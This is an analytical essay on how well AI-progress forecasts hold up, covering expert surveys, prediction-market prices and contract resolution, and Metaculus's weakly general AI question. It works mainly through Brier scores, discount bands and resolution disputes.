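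Levermore gives the respondents a Brier score of 0.21 and calls this "a fairly good job". Straight-line estimates for all 32 milestones give 0.22, so his rounding made little difference. However, because 10 of the 32 milestones happened, a forecast of 31% for every one would also score 0.21. Choosing that figure would require knowing the total in hindsight, but not which tasks were easier.

Levermore thinks the respondents knew which tasks were easier, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. But he shuffled them only once, and the result was worse than average. Under his rounding, the average score over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the respondents did. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that they could tell which tasks were easier.

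### Doubtful verdicts

In his 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the same milestones and counted 11 as achieved, including the high school history essay, which Levermore had rejected. A second table in the article has only nine, because it leaves out constructing a video of a scene from a new angle and transcribing speech as well as a human. These three milestones are therefore in doubt. Others probably should be too, such as giving "good answers" to questions with no definite answer, since respondents had to decide for themselves how good an answer needed to be.

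The score depends heavily on such verdicts:

| Verdicts | Milestones achieved | Brier score with Levermore's rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Levermore's lower limit | 7 | 0.14 |
| Alexander's second table | 9 | 0.19 |
| Levermore's best guess | 10 | 0.21 |
| Alexander's first table | 11 | 0.24 |
| Levermore's upper limit | 15 | 0.34 |

The scores for 7 and 15 assume that all the changed verdicts concern milestones counted as 10%, so they are near the extremes of the possible scores. If the five extra successes included all four of the failures at 50%, the score for 15 would be 0.24. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the respondents could have done much better or clearly worse than that within Levermore's interval.

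One copy of Levermore's post gives a score of 0.19 instead of 0.21, although both copies say that 10 milestones had happened. Rejecting one more of the six surprise successes would produce exactly that difference, but he may have had another reason.

The respondents expected nine milestones to happen, which would be reasonable if only seven did. If 15 did, they clearly expected too few, because 15 or more would have had about a 1% chance if their forecasts were right and the milestones were independent.

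Levermore's lopsided interval suggests that the true number is more likely to be above 10 than below it. A laboratory may have been able to build a champion Angry Birds player but never tried, in which case Levermore would record a no. His method has a larger m than f in the misclassification formula.

### "Just right", and the survey that followed

Alexander judged the 2016 respondents "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. This even split is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because all six early milestones had median forecasts of 2026, and in 2023 it was too soon for any milestone with that date to count as late.

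Nine milestones had median dates before 2023, so about half of them should have happened on time if the respondents were calibrated. By Alexander's dates, only poker did. Three more came six to 12 months late, which is excusable because "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to do the work. The other five had not happened. Counting the three late milestones as on time brings the total to four out of nine, which is what a calibrated group would expect. Without that allowance, the total is one out of nine, and a calibrated group would do that badly only about 2% of the time.

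Levermore thinks AI progressed faster than the respondents expected in writing and coding, but slower in games and robotics. As in the Metaculus tournament, opposite biases can cancel out and make forecasts look accurate overall.

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked mostly new respondents the same questions, and their forecasts were much worse. Alexander reports that a panel of three judges found that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones. The median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years.

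Respondents also gave future dates to milestones that AI systems had already reached:

| Milestone | Achieved, according to Alexander | Median forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 |
| Grouping unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2025 |
| Writing simple Python code | 2021 | 2025 |

The questions may partly explain this. A researcher who knows that a program beat poker champions in 2019, and then sees a question about when AI will do so, might assume that AI Impacts means something harder. Alexander replies that the five ChatGPT milestones had not yet been met when people answered, so respondents had no such reason to misread those questions. That is a good reply, but the same product met all five milestones, so they are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

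Respondents may also have stricter standards than the judges, and a survey can't distinguish a strict standard from ignorance. The same problem affects questions about AGI. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. Some of their disagreement must be about whether current systems count as AGI, since they were all considering the same systems.

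Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a task of medium difficulty, whatever the current year is. If so, the 2016 group's accuracy was partly luck. He points out that the typical median date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. This is weak evidence by itself, since a constant yearly chance of success would justify moving the date of an unachieved milestone by six years. The dates given for milestones that AI systems had already reached are harder to defend.

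The 2016 answers are worth grading again because 28 of the 32 median dates had passed by the summer of 2026, compared with the nine that Alexander could check. Two of the other four concern mathematics, where the respondents seem to have been far too cautious. They expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051. Respondents to the 2022 survey moved this forward to 2027. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad for school pupils in 2025, so the 2051 forecast now looks badly wrong.

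### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways: as high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and as full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation. It tells respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption" in both cases.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives both dates from it. The table adds them to the earlier ones from Grace and colleagues:

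| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for machines that can do every task has moved from 45 years away to 18. In every survey, the date for machines that can do every occupation is between 56 and 104 years later. These forecasts are inconsistent because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

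If the definitions mean nearly the same thing, these forecasts cannot both be calibrated. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 answers, the pooled chance by 2110 was 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations. For both to be calibrated over many such pairs of questions, the same events would have to happen 80% of the time and also 50% of the time. As with nested questions, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, here by at least 15 percentage points, which is half the gap between them.

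Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they give reasons why respondents might not have treated the questions as equivalent. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". A war or a ban on AI research could delay automation, so forecasts made without this assumption should be later.

But disruption can't explain most of the gap. In 2023, respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave a median 30% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, and a median 2% chance that every occupation would be automated by then. Respondents would have to expect disruption to block automation about 14 times out of 15 for disruption alone to explain the difference.

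The order of the questions probably matters more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents forecast four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest case are likely to give a later date. If so, 2116 might be the more careful answer, but the 2047 date would have come from people who had not considered the hard cases.

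Respondents might also think that an occupation involves more than a list of tasks. Each date could then be a calibrated forecast of what respondents had in mind, but whoever resolves the question has only the written definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would also explain why the dates differ. The instruction to think about feasibility rules out that reading, though some respondents may have made the same mistake.

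### The effect of the format

The question format also affects the forecast date, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so a difference this large is almost certainly due to the format. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

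The way a question is asked also affects forecasts of narrower milestones. In 2016, people asked when AI would have a 50% chance of composing a top-40 song said ten years, but those asked for the chance of it happening within ten years said 27.5%. Levermore compared the two formats on ten milestones and found that asking for the chance within a fixed number of years gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

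Levermore's scores don't cover the half of the respondents who received fixed years. Their first deadline passed in 2026, so their ten-year probabilities can be scored directly, without curve fitting. Comparing the two halves would show which format produced better forecasts for these milestones. Without that comparison, there is little basis for choosing between the earlier and the later answer.

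People usually report the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. AI Impacts did much the same in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, although it acknowledged that leaving out the occupation answers biased the headline date.

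Adamczewski treats the questions as one and takes the median of all the curves, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This wide range is a fairer summary than a single year, but pooling two incompatible sets of answers doesn't make the result calibrated.

### Who answers

A survey can measure what published researchers say, and whether their answers have changed, as long as the people who reply resemble those who don't. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (about 10%). It analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its names from.

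In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare responded to their survey at similar rates. This makes some imbalances in the sample less likely, but it doesn't show whether people with strong views about AI were more likely to respond. Views do differ between groups. In the first three surveys, for instance, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America.

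Epoch AI analysed a 2025 survey that used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. Most participants had a few years' experience in AI, and half expected it by 2030, 12 years before the date from the AI Impacts survey taken at about the same time. The number of respondents doesn't show that either group is right. The narrow band around AI Impacts' pooled curve shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, which could still be wrong by decades.

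Respondents also had nothing to gain from being accurate. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents are experts in AI research, not necessarily in forecasting. Many had probably never thought about when AI would master Angry Birds before the survey.

Older predictions don't settle how far to trust these surveys. Breezy Scroll's article on the 2023 survey, *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, reports the scholar Émile Torres's claim that such polls have a poor track record, and mentions a 2012 finding that AI experts predict no better than other people. That finding is almost certainly Armstrong and Sotala's comparison, which rests on a spreadsheet mistake.

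The most useful missing evidence is a track record for each respondent. Someone who forecasts four tasks once gives far too few answers to measure their calibration, and only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016. AI Impacts therefore can't identify accurate respondents and give them more weight in the next survey. LEAP could eventually do this by surveying the same panel repeatedly.

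## Prediction markets on distant AI events

The main reason to expect more from prediction market prices than from surveys is that traders, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are careless. News reports often present a price of 12 cents as a 12% chance, which is reasonable for many contracts that pay out next week. But the price of a contract that pays out in four years can be far from what any trader believes.

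### When a price equals a probability

Besides "yes" contracts, exchanges such as Kalshi sell "no" contracts, which pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. Before fees, the two prices add up to $1, so a trader who thinks 30 cents is too much for "yes" can buy "no" for 70 cents.

How traders bet affects whether the 30-cent price also matches their average belief. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reviews the theory. If traders bet cautiously, valuing every percentage gain in their wealth equally, and their beliefs are spread symmetrically, the price equals the average belief. If they stake everything on whichever side looks profitable, a price of p implies only that the average belief is between p² and 2p − p². At 30 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 9% to 51%.

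Traders who bet all their money also pull the price towards 50 cents. Suppose 1,000 traders bet their entire $100 each and the price settles at 30 cents. For each pair of contracts, the "yes" buyer pays 30 cents and the "no" buyer pays 70, so 300 traders must have bought "yes" and 700 "no". Most traders therefore think the chance is below 30%, so the price is closer to 50 cents than most of their estimates are.

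### Money locked up for years

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) added waiting time to this theory. A trader who pays for a contract today and collects years later gives up the return she could have earned elsewhere.

Suppose a trader thinks an AI milestone has a 25% chance, the contract pays $1 in four years, and she can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in four years is worth 1/1.05⁴ = 82.3 cents to her now. "Yes" is therefore worth 0.25 × 82.3 = 20.6 cents to her, and "no" is worth 0.75 × 82.3 = 61.7 cents. She will buy "yes" only below 20.6 cents, and "no" only when "yes" is above 38.3 cents, since the two prices add up to a dollar.

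The trader neither buys nor sells at any price between about 21 and 38 cents. If every trader agrees with her, "yes" can stay at 35 cents for a long time, and newspapers will report a 35% chance even though none of the traders believes it.

In general, if money elsewhere grows by a factor β before the payout, someone who believes q will not trade while the price of "yes" is between q/β and 1 − (1 − q)/β. The width of this band is 1 − 1/β, whatever she believes, so it depends only on the waiting time and the return elsewhere:

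| Years until payout | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" when "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8 cents | 28.6 cents |
| 4 | 20.6 cents | 38.3 cents |
| 10 | 15.3 cents | 54.0 cents |

The range of prices at which a trader has no reason to trade extends much further above her estimate of an unlikely event's probability than below it, because "no" shares cost more and so tie up more money. Even if everyone is certain that a milestone won't happen within four years, nobody gains by correcting a price of 17 cents, and it isn't worth paying more than 82 cents for a share that is certain to pay a dollar at the end of that period. The wait for payment therefore tends to make prices too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias.

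A deadline adds a further asymmetry, since only "yes" can pay out early. If the trader spreads her 25% probability evenly over the four years, "yes" is worth 22.7 cents to her instead of 20.6. The value of "no" doesn't change, so the band runs from about 23 to 38 cents.

Interest on positions would narrow the original band. If the exchange pays 3% a year on what a trader spent, whether she wins or loses, the band shrinks to between 23 and 31 cents. At 4% it runs from 24 to 28 cents, and at 5% it disappears.

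Intrade, the exchange that Page and Clemen studied, paid a bank rate on balances above $20,000, but its prices for distant events were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that many traders wanted a much higher return than the bank rate. A skilled trader who makes 2% per bet can earn about 10% from five bets in a row, but not while her money is tied up in a long contract. If she requires 15% a year, the four-year band runs from 14 to 57 cents.

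The calculation assumes that the trader holds the contract until it pays out, which Page and Clemen acknowledge is a simplification. A trader who sees "yes" at 35 cents and expects it to fall to 25 within months can buy "no" at 65 cents and sell it at 75. This probably keeps some prices closer to people's beliefs than the band implies. But she has to find a buyer, and if the price doesn't move, she has to wait for the payout.

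A 2% yearly chance that the exchange fails and keeps her money would also widen the band, to between 19 and 43 cents. Some traders may also pay more for "yes" than they think it is worth, as insurance against losing their jobs to fast AI progress.

### Fees and thin trading

Kalshi charges a trader who accepts another trader's offer 7% of P(1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. Traders who post offers now pay about a quarter of that, according to River Markets' *Kalshi fees*. At a price of 25 cents, the full fee is 1.3 cents. Including this fee would widen the four-year band to about 19–40 cents, so the four-year wait matters far more than the fee.

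Thin trading makes it unclear which price to quote. In early 2026, Octagon AI listed Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 at 48 cents for "yes" and 57 cents for "no", and gave the probability as 48%. But buying "no" for 57 cents was equivalent to selling "yes" for 43 cents, so the market's estimate lay between 43% and 48%, even before adjusting for the wait for the contract to pay out.

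The best price may also be available only for small bets. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi market on US inflation in which traders could buy just $33.60 worth of "yes" at the displayed price of 32 cents.

Most of the money goes to bets that pay out quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly trading and 37% of Polymarket's. According to the same post, the exchanges neglect important questions, such as whether current methods will lead to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned, because such questions are often distant or hard to resolve.

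### How well past prices matched outcomes

Page and Clemen tested their theory on 1,787 Intrade markets with 512,612 trades. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. For political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias of prices toward 50 cents was stronger more than 100 days before the payout than closer to it.

They also found that a trader who bought "yes" above 50 cents and sold it below 50 would have earned an average return of 9.55% in the later half of their data. The profit disappeared only for a trader who required 25% a year. So ordinary bank interest can't explain why traders left the bias in place, though extreme impatience or better bets elsewhere could.

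The theory fails at the extremes. It predicts that nobody will buy "yes" at 97 cents a year before the payout if banks pay 5%, but people did. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders like gambling or want to influence the published price. Such traders may make many of the trades in very distant contracts, which would be a reason to trust those prices less.

On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the same kind of bias close to the payout, when the wait for money can hardly explain it. They examined 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. The forecasting error is smaller than that loss suggests. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, but the price is off by only two percentage points.

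The bias appeared in the busiest markets as well as the quiet ones. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce it with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. If they are right, paying interest on AI contracts would remove only part of the problem.

Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, reports that across 41.6 million Kalshi trades, traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly resolve no. Traders might do the same on questions like "Will a company announce AGI this year?", though the result doesn't show this for AI.

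The largest study, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), covers 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. It converts each price p into log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and estimates the slope, the number the log odds must be multiplied by to match the outcomes. A slope of 1 means the prices need no such correction, and a slope above 1 means they were too close to 50 cents.

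The average slope on Kalshi was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. At a slope of 1.32, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a 14% chance and a price of 80 cents to 86%. Page and Clemen found something close to this on a different exchange a decade earlier. But the slope varied widely by subject. More than a month before closing, it was 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation among his groups is noise.

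Calibration doesn't always improve as a contract nears its end. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, a 2026 study of bets on US basketball, baseball and ice hockey, found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not as its end approached. Contracts that combined several games were miscalibrated even when bets on the individual games were not. A contract that requires one AI system to pass several tests could have a similar problem, but sports bets are weak evidence for that.

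None of these studies says much about AI in 2030:

| Study | Contracts | Longest wait covered | Contracts on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and Clemen | 1,787 | 649 days | No separate category |
| Bürgi and colleagues | 46,282 | 10 days | No separate category |
| Le | 429,000 | Over a month, as one group | No separate category |

Page and Clemen don't report how many of their markets ran for more than a year, and the 421 markets that weren't about sport or politics lasted at most 107 days. Le puts contracts with five weeks left in the same group as contracts with two years left. His Kalshi data begin in July 2021, so they include no prices from more than four and a half years before the outcome.

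Le's data also has the censoring problem because he uses resolved contracts, and those with deadlines after 2025 are normally included only if they resolved yes.

Some very good scores are weak evidence of foresight. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a forum analysis of 7,661 resolved markets, reports a Brier score of 0.025. A calibrated market would get that score if every question were priced at 2.6 or 97.4 cents, so most of the outcomes must have been nearly obvious by the time the author recorded the prices.

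### Play money

Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana, is the only market whose calibration on AI questions has been measured on a sizeable sample. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a forum post from August 2026, compares prices at three points in each market's life with the outcomes. Early prices were about 8 percentage points too high on average, and the gap shrank to one percentage point shortly before resolution.

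The post measures accuracy with a skill score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for always forecasting the overall share of yes outcomes. For 4,215 AI markets, of which 32% resolved yes, the score was 0.165 three days after the market opened, 0.312 at the midpoint and 0.637 three days before resolution. The early AI prices had a Brier score of about 0.18, compared with 0.22 for forecasting 32% every time. Across all subjects, prices in new markets that took about a year to resolve were barely more accurate than the overall share of yes outcomes.

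These numbers are provisional at best. A reader pointed out that the author had selected markets by how long they lasted and how many people eventually traded in them, which nobody could have known at the time of the forecast. The author agreed, found the problem hard to fix and said he would withdraw the post. His sample also included more than 6,000 markets on New Year's resolutions, few of which people kept, and these markets probably account for part of the 8 points.

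Manifold's traders bet play money, called mana, so they lose no bank interest by waiting, and the no-trade band should affect prices there less. They still can't use that mana on quicker bets, and they have less reason to correct a wrong price. The post has no matched set of questions from Kalshi or Polymarket, so it doesn't settle whether play money does better or worse than real money on distant questions.

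### Who settles a dispute

On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events meet a contract's criteria, according to Astral Codex Ten. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally resolves it, though moderators can step in.

Polymarket's staff resolved disputes until early 2022, when the company handed that job to UMA after a settlement with US regulators. UMA's token holders vote on disputes, with more weight given to those who own more tokens, and voters in the minority pay a penalty. Each voter therefore has to guess how the others will vote. Astral Codex Ten argues that the true answer is the natural one for voters to converge on, and that token holders want to protect UMA's reputation because it supports the token's value.

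That argument is convincing when the answer is clear, but when the wording is ambiguous, voters may look to precedent or to the largest voters. Some traders try to predict decisions by watching UMA.rocks, a group that pools its members' tokens and cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes.

In 2026 The Wall Street Journal compared a year of UMA votes with Polymarket accounts. It linked at least 60% of active voters to a Polymarket account. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money at stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held over half the votes.

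The newspaper's figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not how often they change a decision. A voter with a stake may have held very few tokens or voted for the right answer. But most voters are anonymous, so the true share of disputes that include a voter with a stake could be higher than one in five.

James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on a few traders who had lost money. A voter known as Scout, who admitted betting on contracts he voted on, argued that people with money at stake research the question properly while others spend five minutes on it.

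According to Polymarket, 0.2% of its contracts reach a UMA vote. This is consistent with Kota's finding that people challenge about 1.5% of proposed resolutions, if most challenges end before a vote. Even if half of the votes produced the wrong answer, that would affect one contract in a thousand, too few to matter in a calibration study of the whole exchange. But most contracts are about things like match results and cryptocurrency prices. A contract on whether a company has announced AGI is much more likely to need a vote.

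A lopsided vote on an ambiguous contract does not necessarily mean the answer was obvious. One trader bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and UMA token holders voted that it covered Hezbollah, with 87% of the tokens in favor. The trader had read the rules carefully and still thinks the decision was wrong.

a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, an essay from a venture capital firm, proposes replacing voters with a language model that the exchange chooses when the contract opens and cannot change later. Traders could then study the judge before they bet. For a contract that ends in 2031, though, someone would have to keep a 2026 model running for five years and then ask it to recognise systems built long after its training.

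### One event with two outcomes

In December 2025, *Time* magazine named "the Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year. Traders had bet $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at Kalshi, but no contract matched the magazine's wording. Some had bet on AI itself and others on industry leaders such as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

Kalshi and Polymarket both decided that "AI" had not won, but they disagreed about whether the people had. The political scientist Erin Lockwood explains in El Financiero that a bet on Huang won on Kalshi and lost on Polymarket.

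Someone who gave Huang a 30% chance would therefore have a Brier score of 0.49 on one exchange and 0.09 on the other for the same forecast. The exchanges resolved the question differently even though the facts were public and undisputed. A calibration study that takes outcomes from the exchanges would record Huang as a success in one dataset and a failure in the other.

Lockwood compares the case with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. When Greece changed the terms of its bonds in 2012, a committee with members from banks that trade the swaps had to decide whether that counted as a default. Its members can have conflicts of interest too, but its decision applied across the market. Prediction exchanges have no shared committee, so traders can't treat similar contracts on two exchanges as the same bet.

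### Contracts on AGI announcements

The main AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay when a company says it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from a trading app, describes the Kalshi contract of the same name. It pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", and OpenAI is the only source used to settle it. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* covers a similar contract on Polymarket, where UMA settles disputes.

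Kalshi also has a broader contract, which Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces. Any company counts if at least two of the listed business news sources cover it. The announcement must state explicitly that the company has achieved AGI, so "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" isn't enough.

| Who must announce AGI | Exchange and date of price | Deadline | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
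| OpenAI | Kalshi, spring 2026 | Before 2027 | 15 cents |
| OpenAI | Kalshi, spring 2026 | Before 2028 | 26 cents |
| OpenAI | Kalshi, spring 2026 | Before 2030 | 44 cents |
| OpenAI | Polymarket, June 2026 | Before 2027 | 12 cents |
| Any company | Kalshi, June 2026 | Before 2029 | 64 cents |
| Any company | Kalshi, June 2026 | Before 2030 | 71 cents |
| Any company | Kalshi, June 2026 | Before 2031 | 73 cents |

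A 64% chance that a company will announce AGI before 2029 is compatible with much later forecasts for AGI itself, because an announcement requires only one company willing to use the word. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2042. According to The Information, Manifold's traders thought AGI was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

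Like LEAP's question about its panel's verdict, these contracts depend on what people say about AGI as well as on whether it exists, so the price alone doesn't show how likely AGI is. Suppose a real AGI would lead to an announcement 95% of the time, and the price implies a 73% chance of an announcement. If the chance of a false claim when no AGI exists is 30%, the chance of AGI is 66%. If the chance of a false claim is 60%, the chance of AGI is only 37%.

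Companies can also choose whether to make an announcement, so a small firm with some press coverage could trigger a payout with a press release, and its staff would know in advance. Kalshi's ban on insider trading forbids them from profiting on that knowledge, but it also keeps the best-informed people out of the market.

The wording of AGI contracts leaves room for dispute. In September 2026 Benzinga reported Jensen Huang's claim that AGI has arrived. Kalshi's broad contract, read strictly, wouldn't pay out on that claim, because it requires a company to officially announce that it has achieved AGI itself. A similar remark by the head of OpenAI would be harder to judge. ClearMarket notes that Polymarket's contract relies on several sources and has no rule for which prevails if they conflict. Traders on a Polymarket contract about Venezuela's election had this problem when the government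 declared one winner and independent observers alleged fraud. Traders in an AGI contract therefore have to forecast how the resolver will rule as well as what the company will do.

Waiting adds its own uncertainty. The table below gives the range of beliefs at which a trader who could earn 5% elsewhere would leave the June prices of the broad contract alone. It assumes that both sides pay out at the deadline and that the exchange pays no interest:

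| Deadline | Price of "yes" | Beliefs that lead to no trade |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 64 cents | 59% to 72% |
| Before 2030 | 71 cents | 66% to 84% |
| Before 2031 | 73 cents | 66% to 91% |

Taken literally, the prices imply that an announcement becomes much less likely after 2029. The chance of one in a given year, if none has come before, is about 19% for 2029 and only 7% for 2030. But traders who expected the yearly chance to hold steady could leave the same prices in place, since few would want to pay 80 cents in 2026 to collect a dollar in 2031. Early payouts on "yes" and any interest on positions would narrow the range of probabilities consistent with each price, though probably not enough to make the two-cent difference between the last two prices meaningful.

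Past calibration can't reliably correct Polymarket's price of 12 cents. Le's average calibration slope for prices more than a month ahead turns it into about 7%. His slope for politics gives 3%, and his slope for entertainment gives 13%. An OpenAI announcement is partly like both subjects, and there is no slope for AI.

The contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 will reach their deadline at the end of 2026. Unless the two exchanges disagree again, the contracts should then provide a single shared outcome, which will be evidence about what traders knew of OpenAI's public statements.

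## Disputed and unsettled AI milestones

A contract with a deadline eventually resolves, but some AI milestones have no deadline and stay unsettled for years, even when most people agree about what AI systems can do. The four cases below show different ways this can happen. They can't show how often it happens, because they are well known partly for being hard to settle. Estimating the frequency would also require knowing the total number of questions.

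### Metaculus's question on weakly general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, opened the site's best-known AI question in January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) resolves when somebody publicly announces a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
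- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play

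The system must also be unified enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it sees in the game. Without this rule, a company could bundle four specialised programs and claim success. Such programs have existed for years. Amer's *Machine Learning Pwns Old-School Atari Games*, in *Scientific American*, describes an algorithm that mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* and then achieved near-perfect scores on other Atari games.

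The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019 and no longer exists. Resolvers can still apply the first test by asking whether a system would have won. But a companion question on Metaculus, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), required the contest to actually award a medal, and the site resolved it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Only five people had entered forecasts, and their median date was July 2031.

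By February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought that only the Atari game was left. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). The use of three different systems is a minor problem, since the newest models can probably do everything the older ones could.

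The details of each test are a bigger problem. People judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time in a Turing test in March 2025, according to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence*, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and 78% on WinoGrande, a harder set. Any model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. No leading company has a reason to exclude them from training, so a strict resolver might never be able to resolve the question as yes.

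Others think the question should have closed long ago. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that controls a computer, describes it as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57 both showed considerable generality. But neither program could do what the other did, and the single-system rule excludes combining the abilities of separate programs.

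Metaculus decides how the question resolves, and its choice would change the score a lot. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance to the milestone happening by 9 January 2026. If Metaculus accepted the argument that the spirit of the question was met and chose a date before then, that forecast would have a Brier score of 0.56, compared with 0.06 under a literal reading.

### Why the median moved later

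The crowd's median date moved earlier during 2025 and then moved later again. The table starts with a February 2025 copy of the Metaculus question and ends with the site's July 2026 list of AGI questions. The last column is for a more demanding question about "general AI".

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | Middle half of the forecast | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | July 2032 |
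| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | – | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | – | October 2032 |

The median forecast moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026. A constant yearly chance of reaching the milestone would account for 11 of those months, because the median would move one month later with each month that passed. Measured from February 2025, the median moved only 10 months later, less than the 17 months a constant chance would produce. Part of the movement since August 2025 reverses an unusually early forecast.

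Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports Mollick's observation that forecasters now expect weakly general AI later than they did before ChatGPT, which seems strange after such rapid progress. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, while the date for general AI moved eight months earlier. Growing doubt about AI in general doesn't seem to explain the delay, since it should have moved both dates later.

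Most people forecasting weakly general AI do not seem to doubt that AI can learn the Atari game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, compared with 100 hours in the weakly general AI question. Even so, its median in November 2025 was April 2026, about a year and a half earlier than the median for weakly general AI. The comparison is rough because the 30-minute question had only 62 forecasters and doesn't require a system that can also take the SAT.

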